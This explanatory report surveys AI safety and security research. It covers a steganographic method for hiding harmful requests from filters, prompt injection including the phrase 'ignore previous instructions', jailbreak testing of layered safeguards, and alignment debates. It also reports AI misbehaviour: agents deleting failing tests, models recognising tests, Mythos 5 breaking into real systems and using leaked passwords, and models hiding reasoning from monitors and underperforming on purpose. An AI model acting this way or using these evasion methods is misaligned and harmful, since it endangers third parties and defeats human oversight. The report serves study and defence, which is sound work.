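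With the primes 3 and 11, *n* is 33. Starting from 2 and squaring ten times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 33 each time, gives 4, 16, 25, 31, 4, 16, 25, 31, 4 and 16. Someone who knows the primes can calculate (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, find that 2¹⁰ leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 20, and get the same answer from 2⁴ = 16. With primes hundreds of digits long and a billion squarings, this shortcut would still be quick, but anyone who didn't know the primes would have to do all billion squarings.

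The attack then has four steps:

1. The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the puzzle's solution to make the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like a random string of zeros and ones.
2. The attacker hides the string in ordinary text. A text generator normally makes random choices between plausible words, and the attacker lets the string make those choices instead. If "soup" and "stew" are equally likely, for example, "soup" can stand for 0 and "stew" for 1.
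3. The model works backwards from the words to the string, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.
4. The filter sees a message about soup. To tell it from an innocent one, the filter would have to solve the puzzle, and it doesn't have time.

Because the hidden string looks random, the altered text is as varied and natural as ordinary text. A filter that could quickly tell them apart could also be used to solve the puzzle quickly, which contradicts the assumption that such puzzles are slow to solve. Much of the technical work goes into recovering the string when some words are likelier than others, as is usually the case in real text.

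The conclusion goes beyond showing that an attack exists, because the attacker can produce these prompts with little computation. But it depends on several assumptions. Time-lock puzzles have to exist, which cryptographers believe but haven't proved. Quantum computers would break the version based on primes, though newer versions may resist them. The filter has to be much faster than the model, and the model has to look for hidden messages and follow them.

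Ball and colleagues admit that such a model is contrived, but reply that flaws dismissed as artificial have caused real losses, such as the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from contracts on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. That is a good reason to take the result seriously, but it doesn't show that any existing model would decode such a prompt. A user could try to teach an ordinary chatbot the code, but the explanation would then be in the prompt, where a filter could read it.

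They also consider filters that check the model's answers. Such a filter works if harmful answers are easy to recognise. The proof covers only answers whose harm is hard to judge, such as a long business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. In that setting, some models can defeat even a filter that runs longer than the model does.

The main result leaves open two kinds of safeguard against harmful prompts. One, which Ball and colleagues favour, examines the model's internal activity as well as its inputs. The other is a filter about as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues object that anyone who trusted such a filter could use it in place of the model, and that anyone who didn't would have to make the filter safe too. The first objection is weaker if the filter has learned only to judge prompts and can't do the model's work. A company might then accept the extra computation.

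### Prompt injection

People who never use an agent can attack it through the emails or web pages it reads. Prompt injection means placing hostile instructions in material that a model reads. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the centre published in December 2025. A recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and one applicant adds hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview.

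Security specialists often compare this with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance and pass the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats that text as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the developer's instructions and the applicant's CV as one sequence of text and predicts what comes next.

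David C concludes that, because of how current models work, prompt injection may never be fully removed in the way SQL injection can be. Developers can make attacks harder by training a model to give priority to its instructions or by marking outside material as data. But the model then has only a learned tendency to ignore hostile instructions, and tests can show only that nobody has overcome it so far. Blocking phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" is weaker still, because an attacker can reword them in endless ways.

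He advises organisations to reduce both the likelihood and the impact of attacks. He recommends that a model reading material from someone should have no more privileges than that person has. An agent reading emails from strangers could then use only the tools that the company would let a stranger use. He also advises organisations to log what the agent does, since an attacker may need several attempts and the failed ones can serve as a warning. If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be unsuitable for the task.

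### A narrower guarantee

Another response is to guarantee something narrower about the system around the model, rather than try to make the model itself immune. David C cites a 2025 paper by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich as one of the first major publications on this approach. Their system, CaMeL, separates the user's trusted instructions from untrusted material.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to find the meeting date in Priya's email and add it to the calendar. CaMeL turns the request into a short program, written in a restricted form of Python, that opens the email, extracts a date and creates a calendar entry. Text in the email can supply the date but can't add a step to the program. If the email also contains a hidden order to forward the company's invoices, the order has no effect because the program has no step that forwards anything.

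An attacker could still tamper with the values. If the user asks the assistant to send a contract to the address in an email, a hostile email can supply the attacker's address. CaMeL therefore labels each piece of data with its origin and checks every use of a tool against a policy, such as a rule that contracts go only to addresses already in the company's records. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with sandboxing, which limits the programs and connections an agent can use. A sandbox that allows email would also allow a plausible message containing confidential data.

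This design aims to be unbreakable in the strictest sense for actions that the policy forbids, and it doesn't rely on the model to recognise an attack. The guarantee is only as good as the policy and the software that enforces it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* argues that some features of Python make it hard to analyse how information flows through a program, and recommends a simpler language built for security.

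The guarantee also leaves out a lot. If Priya's email contains a false date, CaMeL will put it in the calendar. The design doesn't solve the recruiter's problem either, because the score has to depend on the CV, and hidden text can still lead the model to give a high score. The recruiter can limit the harm by having a person read the CVs before inviting anyone.

Agents also complete fewer tasks under CaMeL's protection, because some tasks depend on instructions that the agent can find only by reading untrusted material. If a user asks an assistant to do whatever the landlord's latest email requires, the assistant can't write the whole program before opening the email. It has to ask the user, or give up, or follow the email's instructions, which removes the protection. This problem is likely to be worse on long tasks, where an agent often has to change its plan because of something it has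 read.

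## How hard the safeguards on language models have become to break

CaMeL limits what an agent can do with its tools, but it doesn't stop a model from telling people dangerous things. For that, companies rely on several imperfect safeguards, and testers measure how much work it takes to defeat them. A jailbreak is any method of getting a model to give help that its safeguards should block. Testers look above all for a universal jailbreak, one reusable method that works on most harmful requests in a domain such as biological weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains that this kind matters most because a single answer would be of little use to someone without training, who would need detailed answers at many stages of making a weapon and couldn't tell which were wrong.

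### The layers

Developers first train the model itself to refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that, with this safeguard alone, GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely to difficult prompts about severe biological harm 94.3% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-5.5 at 95.8%. It also avoided refusing harmless questions about advanced biology 98.9% of the time, up from 91.7%.

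Refusal training does much worse against people who set out to defeat it. Sharma and colleagues collected jailbreak attempts that worked on a model with no safeguards and tried them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose refusal training stopped only 14% of them.

The second layer is a set of classifiers, which filter both the user's prompts and the model's answers. In GPT-5.6, a fast classifier picks out conversations about biology or hacking. A slower model then checks whether the answer breaks OpenAI's rules and blocks it if it does. In a deliberately difficult test, this system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology examples and 80.6% of the high-risk hacking examples.

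The third layer is account monitoring. If an account keeps setting off the classifiers, OpenAI may review its history, restrict what it can ask about or close it. Every failed attempt therefore carries a risk for the attacker that tests with authorised accounts don't measure. OpenAI also lets vetted security researchers and biologists apply for looser limits. In a fourth layer, applied before the others, developers remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model has less to reveal.

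If layers of safeguards fail independently, their failure rates multiply. If refusal training lets 5.7% of dangerous biology requests through and the classifiers miss 5.2% of those, only 0.3% get past both. In practice, a prompt designed to get past one layer may also get past the next. OpenAI says it trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers so that they are less likely to fail on the same prompts.

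### From written rules to a classifier

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers start from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. For chemical weapons, the forbidden subjects include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted ones include high-school chemistry and the properties of household products. A model without refusal training writes requests on all these subjects, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any accidental refusals. Software then varies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. The classifiers learn from these examples and from ordinary harmless requests. If a new danger appears, the developers can edit the list and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

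One classifier reads the user's prompt. The other reads the answer as the model writes it, keeps estimating the chance that the complete answer will be harmful, and stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also more answers to innocent questions.

Anthropic invited 405 people to break a prototype safeguard, and about 183 actively took part. It offered up to $15,000 for a method that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high for detail as one from a model without safeguards. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% range 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. No report answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required full detail, no report answered more than five.

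The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a useful chatbot. A later version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. It blocked over 95% of the jailbreak attempts that had mostly got past refusal training, but human testers didn't attack it directly. The paper therefore showed that one system could withstand thousands of hours of attack and that another was practical to run, but not that a single system could do both.

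Partial answers may help an attacker less than they seem to. The most successful participant got full answers to six of the ten questions. In a simplified version of Sharma and colleagues' calculation, a weapon takes ten steps, and the attacker has an independent 60% chance of getting a full answer for each. The chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This applies LeCun's argument about compounding errors to the attacker, and it has the same weakness, because someone stuck on one step can try again or look for the answer in a library.

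### The 2026 version

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing of the earlier design turned up four universal jailbreaks, after an average of 27 hours' work each. The replacement evaluates each answer together with the question that prompted it.

Reading everything twice takes a lot of computation, so the researchers added a linear probe, which converts a weighted sum of the model's internal activity as it writes into a probability of harm. The model has already computed that activity, so the probe adds almost no computation. In one example, it needs about 377,000 operations for each fragment of text, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. The probe checks every conversation and passes about 5.5% of the traffic to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores to decide whether to block those conversations.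 Ball and colleagues' proof about filters does not rule out this design.

The table compares four systems. A jailbreak counts as serious here if, on more than five of eight questions, it produced answers with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's.

| System | Computing cost (earlier classifiers = 100) | Serious jailbreaks | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
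| One classifier for question and answer | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Testers found no universal jailbreak in the last system in an estimated 1,736 hours. It refused 500 of every million requests, and some of those refusals may have been correct. Its cost of 3.5% is a percentage of the earlier classifiers' cost, not of the model's. If those classifiers added about 24% to the cost of running the model, as the practical version of 2025 did, the new system adds less than 1%.

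The evidence that the final system is harder to break is weaker than the evidence that it is cheaper to run. At the earlier classifiers' failure rate, the final system's 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The combined results for the three newer designs are better evidence that the redesign helped, with 8 serious jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the earlier design. But Cunningham and colleagues mention that experts outside the bounty programme used substantial effort and automated tools to find universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, where the paid testers had found none.

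### Expert time

Anthropic designed these tests of its own product. The longest public series of tests across companies comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, whose staff act as attackers and record how long they need. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to break the first system's safeguards against biological misuse, using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the second system's safeguards took over seven hours and required a new method, about 40 times as much work.

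| Published | System | Type of request | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Unnamed, the earlier of two | Biological | 10 minutes |
| December 2025 | Unnamed, released six months later | Biological | Over 7 hours |
| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Hacking | 6 hours |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Hacking | Often within hours |

The GPT-5.5 figure appears in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI updated its safeguards after that test, but a configuration problem prevented the AI Security Institute from checking whether the final version worked. The GPT-5.6 result comes from OpenAI's system card, and the institute's blog listed no separate post about it by 26 October 2026.

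Safeguards may still be improving, even though the times have levelled off at six or seven hours. The later rows concern hacking, which is harder to guard against than biological misuse because so many legitimate programmers ask similar questions. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the institute's staff, puts the time needed to break safeguards at five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. If that gap still held, six hours for hacking would be a considerable improvement. Real attackers would also have less help than the testers of GPT-5.6, who could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its rules, and see at once how the classifiers had labelled each attempt.

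The institute's methods have also improved. In February 2026 it announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. Hours of expert work are therefore an inconsistent measure of a safeguard's strength, since the same safeguard becomes quicker to break as experts get better tools.

In data from a public contest, models' general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attack. The UK AI Security Institute attributes most of the difference between models to how much effort each company puts into its defences. The institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it has tested.

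### The price of a jailbreak

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, ran the same kinds of attack on four models and estimated what an attacker using its software would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. It defined a universal jailbreak as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The software recombines components of known jailbreaks, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). FAR.AI tested each model with 1,500 attacks, of which 1,000 were random combinations and 500 followed experts' guidance.

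| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

The costs for Grok and Gemini apply to an attacker who makes little effort. When experts guided the search, the success rate per attack was about 12 times as high on Grok and 26 times as high on Gemini.

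FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol, while the institute found them in every round of testing. Both results can be true. If 1,500 independent attacks all fail, attacks of that kind probably succeed less than once in 500 tries, because at a higher rate the chance of 1,500 straight failures would be under 5%. But this estimate applies only to attacks drawn from the same pool, and the institute's experts could invent new ones and adjust them after each attempt. Before releasing the model, OpenAI also worked on fixing the jailbreaks the institute had reported, though the institute expected that more testing would reveal similar ones.

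The $14,200 is therefore a lower bound on the cost of finding a jailbreak by FAR.AI's method, and a cheaper method may exist. Seven hours of work by an expert charging $300 an hour would cost $2,100. Even a much more expensive search can miss jailbreaks that another method finds. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Even at a dollar an hour, that would cost about 50 times FAR.AI's bound. The best jailbreak it found succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks, and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. People at the institute still found others, which appeared to leave the model's abilities intact.

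Some specialists had expected defences to do worse. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a podcast interview with FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, describes him as "fairly bearish" until recently about protecting AI from people who want to do as much harm as possible. Gleave had worked on robustness for a decade, including the attack on the Go program KataGo. His pessimism wasn't a dated forecast that can be checked, but it was reasonable given how poorly image programs had resisted altered pictures. Chatbot companies do, however, have more ways to respond to an attack than were available for those programs.

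### A scale for severity

A count of universal jailbreaks doesn't measure how much harm each one could do. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with hacking. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes its four ratings, each from 0 to 3.

| Rating | 0 | 3 |
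|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than other available tools | About as capable as the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | One specific task or target | At least two unrelated kinds of hacking |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer it | A novice can use it with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

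The first two ratings measure severity, and the last two measure likelihood. The forum combines them into an overall grade from low to critical, and the capability gain rating limits how low or high that grade can be. The institute's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol would probably rate high for capability gain, because the model kept its abilities, and low for ease of discovery, because the testers had special access. The forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then.

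Capability gain depends on what else is available, so the same jailbreak can get a lower rating as other tools improve. This makes sense for deciding which fault to fix first, because fixing one adds little protection if an attacker can get equal help elsewhere. But the rating could mislead as a measure of danger over time. If a freely available model became able to do everything a guarded model can, jailbreaks of the guarded one would score zero for capability gain, even though attackers would have gained power. The forum says a jailbreak that scores zero isn't necessarily harmless, and that companies should handle it through their ordinary security procedures.

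### Models anyone can download

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its internal numbers, so that people can run it on their own computers. Most layers of protection then stop working. Users can cheaply train the refusals away and run the model without the classifiers. The developer has no accounts to close and can't fix copies already downloaded. Davies estimates that open-weight models are 15 times easier to break than closed ones. FAR.AI reported in May 2026 that low-skill attackers got past the safeguards of DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, at least 98% of the time in every high-risk area it tested.

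Filtering the training data is more promising, because users can't extract knowledge that a model never acquired. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) tested this by removing text about biology with both peaceful and harmful uses from the training data. The filtered models did badly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats, but their general abilities were unaffected. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens meant to restore the missing knowledge.

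That is a strong result for an open-weight safeguard, but the attack it withstood took fairly little computation. The model had 6.9 billion parameters, according to the ML Safety Newsletter. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so 300 million tokens take about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, which a single high-end chip could do in less than a day. Collecting suitable text might be harder than paying for the computation. The newsletter also points out that filtering doesn't help if attackers give the model the missing material while using it. Agents that can search for documents make this limitation more serious.

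Anthropic also tried filtering in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), which removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data and trained models from scratch. The models kept their useful abilities, and their margin over guessing on a test of harmful knowledge fell by 33%, leaving two thirds of the measured harmful knowledge in place. If guessing earns 25%, for instance, a model that would have scored 34% without filtering would score 31% with it.

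In October 2026 the AI Security Institute reported on filtering training data for open-weight protein models, which work with biological sequences rather than ordinary language. Filtering removed the targeted capabilities and little else, but its effects might not withstand further training. *Deep Ignorance* found more resistance to further training in language models, perhaps because filtering works better for them or because the paper's test wasn't demanding enough.

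### The weakest available model

If several models can give an attacker the same help, the attacker only has to pay to break the least protected one. Suppose Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could both do a certain task. Raising the cost of jailbreaking Sol from $14,200 to $1 million would make no difference to someone who could jailbreak Grok for $58. An open-weight model may cost even less to use. FAR.AI therefore argues that the security of the whole field depends heavily on its least protected advanced models.

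Stronger safeguards do help prevent misuse of abilities that only the best-defended models have, until a less protected model catches up. The institute calls this period an "adaptation buffer", during which people can put the same abilities to good use and prepare for attacks. In July 2026 it found that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. A software company could fix many known faults in four months, but a hospital with old equipment might need years.

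The cost of a jailbreak also affects some attackers more than others. A government can easily afford $14,200, though it probably has experts who need the model less. Novices have the most to gain from a model's help, but the institute expects them to take far longer than its own experts did to develop a similar jailbreak. If an expert publishes the method, novices no longer have to develop it themselves, and the company has to fix the flaw before many people use it. Nobody can fix every copy of an open-weight model.

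Making safeguards more expensive to break is therefore worthwhile, mainly because it gives defenders time and deters amateurs, but it isn't enough while a comparably capable model is cheap to break. The most useful improvement now would be to the models with the weakest safeguards. FAR.AI says that every weakness it found is of a known type that other companies already defend against, and it has published a minimum standard based on those defences. Bringing Grok and Gemini up to that standard would raise the lowest cost of breaking any of the four models more than further work on Claude or GPT would. Open-weight models would then be the cheapest route for attackers, and the only safeguard that users can't simply remove from those models is data filtering, which researchers have shown to work mainly on small models.

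## How far present progress tells us about more capable systems

Developers have corrected many faults in today's models. Anthropic almost eliminated blackmail by its models in its audits, and an expert now needs hours instead of minutes to break the best safeguards. We can conclude that developers will also be able to correct much more capable models only if we assume that faults will remain visible, that people will still be able to judge the models' work, and that methods will improve as fast as the stakes rise.

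Suppose a coding agent deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program. A reviewer has to notice the deletion and understand enough of the program to know that the agent had no good reason for it. The developer then has to find a change in training that stops this behaviour before a hospital gives a similar agent control of its records. All of this is realistic today. But if the agent rewrote a million lines overnight in a style no programmer could follow, the developer might never learn that the agent needed correcting, even if they had an effective way to do it.

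### Four views of the same evidence

Jan Leike argues in *Alignment is not solved* that developers don't have to align a superintelligent system themselves if they can build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust to do it well. That model could work on aligning its successors, and people should be able to check its work because alignment research is their own field. When he wrote, Claude was producing almost all of the research code. In an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools.

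Leike doesn't expect present methods to keep working unchanged. Once people can't understand what a model is doing, he says, improving it will be like raising the score on a test they can't look at and don't fully trust. Anthropic's researchers made little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", which have no clear rule for telling a good answer from a bad one, despite spending much of 2025 on them.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger says he would probably pick Claude 3 Opus over a typical person, judging by what each would want on full reflection. He still worries because the original reasons to expect alignment to be difficult concern systems that nobody has built yet. One reason is that a person overseeing a smarter system can't be sure which of its answers are right. At present, a reviewer can read the record of what a model did and tell whether it misbehaved, so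 developers can check whether a fix has worked. Reviewers sometimes need another model's help, but only because the records are long. Hubinger's other reason is that a model might behave well in every situation people can check, for reasons that don't hold elsewhere. Models have already behaved well for such reasons, though so far this has been easy to spot.

In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, sets out his intuition that more capable models are also better aligned, but that alignment is improving too slowly for the ways people are using them. For example, if a new model makes half as many serious mistakes per task but people give it ten times as many tasks, the number of serious mistakes rises fivefold. Barak is most encouraged that alignment has kept improving even though models already produce more than people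 can reliably supervise, because developers can use models to monitor other models. This works only as long as the monitors don't collude with the models they watch. He also wants researchers to study large groups of agents as well as single conversations. Anthropic has since reported that teams of agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than agents working alone.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the inference from present progress to more capable systems. They argue that developers have only corrected faults in systems that couldn't stop them from doing so. At some point a developer may build a system that can, perhaps by copying itself to other computers or by hiding its goals until nobody can switch it off. If that system has the wrong goals, nobody gets a second attempt, so the alignment method has to work the first time on a kind of system it has never been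 tried on.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, quotes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as calling for a halt to AI development until alignment is solved. Großmann doubts that it can be, since no finite set of tests can certify how a system will behave in an unlimited range of situations. That is true, but test flights can't certify an aircraft for every situation either, and airlines only need the failure rate to be low. The comparison with aircraft fails if an AI system can tell a test from real use, because it could then behave differently in each.

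The main reply to Yudkowsky and Soares is that AI has improved gradually. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough. He argues that models are too expensive and improve too steadily for any single new one to gain a decisive advantage, so developers can fail many times and learn from their failures.

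Gradual progress means that the last system people can correct will be similar in ability to the first one they can't. The two could still behave very differently if they had hidden goals, because such a system has a reason to behave well only while it expects to be caught misbehaving. The argument about a single attempt is therefore strong if systems at that level are likely to have hidden goals, and much weaker if they aren't.

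### Human-like models and older predictions

In 2019 Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun were still debating whether anyone could get AI to understand human values. It wasn't clear how to teach those values to a system like AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself. Language models have largely settled the question, because they learn from human writing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says they also inherit a wide range of humanlike motivations from it. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, according to Transformer. He finds current models more aligned than he had expected.

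All this counts against the older picture of a ruthless optimiser, a system that pursues one badly stated goal without knowing what else people want. Broadly capable systems could have turned out that way, but they didn't. It is much weaker evidence against the possibility of a system that understands human values and gives them no weight. Nick Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goal never assumed that the system would be ignorant of human values. The reply also depends on the human-like character surviving later training, contrary to the argument about training on long tasks. Amodei himself puts the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%.

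### An illustrative calculation

These people mostly agree about how current models behave, but they disagree about how surprising that behaviour would be if alignment were hard. Bayes' rule shows why this disagreement matters. The example below uses invented numbers and only two possibilities, "easy" and "hard", although Olah's scale has five marks.

Suppose somebody starts with even odds, and a new model then passes its alignment tests. If a pass is 90% likely when alignment is easy and 60% likely when it is hard, the probability of "easy" becomes

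(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6.

The good result raises the probability of the easy case only from 50% to 60%, because it would probably have happened in the hard case too. A failure would have been more informative. It is 10% likely in the easy case and 40% likely in the hard one, so it would have lowered the probability of the easy case to 20%.

Ten independent passes would raise the probability to about 98%, but passes that share a cause aren't independent. If models pass in the hard case because people can still read and understand their output, a second pass under the same conditions is almost certain after the first and adds almost no evidence.

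Much of the dispute between Leike and Hubinger is about the 60%. Leike can point out that the 2025 tests were real ones, because some researchers had expected heavy reinforcement learning to produce deceptive agents. The early signs were bad, but fairly simple training then removed most of the problem. Hubinger can answer that developers could train away overt misbehaviour even if the full problem needed an effort like the Apollo programme. If a pass is 85% likely even in the hard case, then passing moves even odds only to 51%.

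### Safety scores and general ability

If safety simply came with ability, each new model would be safer without special effort, and safety methods wouldn't have to keep up with the stakes. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how far this is true in *Safetywashing*. They combined 12 ability benchmarks into one score for each of 26 chat models, using the single direction along which the models differed most, which captured about 71% of the variation. They then correlated the models' ranking by ability with their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings match, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

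| What a high score means | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|
| Recognises right and wrong in everyday cases | 0.82 |
| Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Gives conversational answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Resists jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| Avoids seeking power in text adventure games | −0.46 |
| Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

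The more capable models of 2024 knew more about ethics but behaved worse on several tests of conduct, which supports the distinction between understanding human values and acting on them. Ren and colleagues warn against "safetywashing", in which a company that has only built a more capable model presents the scores in the top rows as progress in safety. Comparing models by Brier score has the same weakness, because the score rewards knowing the answers as well as knowing how sure to be. Its correlation with accuracy was 0.96, compared with 0.20 for a measure of calibration alone.

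A high correlation between a test's scores and models' ability can also be good news. If the test measures something people need, researchers can leave that problem to the ordinary improvement of models and work on others, as Ren and colleagues recommend. The negative correlations could change with new training methods, since they describe models that companies trained with the methods of the time.

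Later studies found weaker links between general ability and safety. In *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined agents are to misuse dangerous abilities, general ability correlated with safety at about 0.10, which accounts for 1% of the variation. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports that the correlation between ability and misalignment shrank from −0.45 to −0.16 when the sample grew from 21 models to 40. Within a single company's models, the correlations had no consistent direction. The company that made a model mattered more, accounting for roughly a third of the differences in rank on misalignment and over half of those on jailbreaks after an adjustment for ability.

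*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models apply human rights to people's actual lives, compares models from the same family. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. GPT-6.1-sol had the highest capability score of the 15 models, but it was barely safer than Kimi-K2.6, which scored 1.06 points lower on capability.

Barak observes that newer models are better aligned. These results fit that observation only if most of the improvement comes from work that companies chose to do. If companies did less of it, alignment could stop improving while ability continued to rise. More encouragingly, *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) found that models with one good behaviour, such as honesty, tend to have others, such as resistance to manipulation. If that holds in more capable systems, tests of the behaviour people can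 check would also give some evidence about the behaviour they can't.

### Evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, which casts doubt on the assumption that faults remain visible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a large test that a model might recognise. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its own staff had given to earlier models, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol produce a new one. Another model simulated the tools. A monitor then flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking.

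| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Serious flags | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Reasoning that mentions a possible test | 2.8% | 9.6% |

In the original conversations, only 0.76% of the reasoning mentioned a test. Recognising tests doesn't seem to explain Astra's better behaviour here, because Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned a test. However, Astra may have recognised some tests without mentioning them.

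Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning included references to being tested in 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5, and in 51% at the maximum setting. Apollo had three days for the work, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra being aligned.

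A model can also look worse because it recognises a test. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, for instance by inventing identities to get malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out using the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes spotted mistakes in the simulation. The result is less worrying if Astra attacked only because it had correctly concluded that nobody could be hurt, and the institute is running further experiments to find out whether that was the reason.

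The incidents at Anthropic show why a model's statement that it is in a simulation isn't enough evidence that it believes so. Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. Each prompt wrongly stated that the model had no internet access. In the worst case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen systems installed it, and one of them leaked passwords that the model used to enter a security company's database. The model wrote repeatedly that all of this was simulated, and in July Anthropic largely accepted that it believed this.

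Anthropic later changed its mind. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the record and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same computer output without the history, were much more likely to think it came from a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue the task.

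The premise that faults remain visible held only after the fact. Anthropic's pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. One of its newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning, would also have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the claim that nothing was real. But the researchers eventually found the fault and could measure it. In a reconstruction, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

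### Reasoning that is harder to read

Companies rely on a model's written reasoning to explain actions that look innocent. For example, a poor result alone may not show whether the model failed honestly or underperformed deliberately. According to OpenAI, Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information, and Astra has more control over what it writes there. In one test, Astra wrote less when told that a monitor was reading its reasoning, which occasionally helped it avoid detection. It could also underperform undetected when asked to. It can do much more without any written reasoning, and the AI Security Institute suggests that the length of task it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold.

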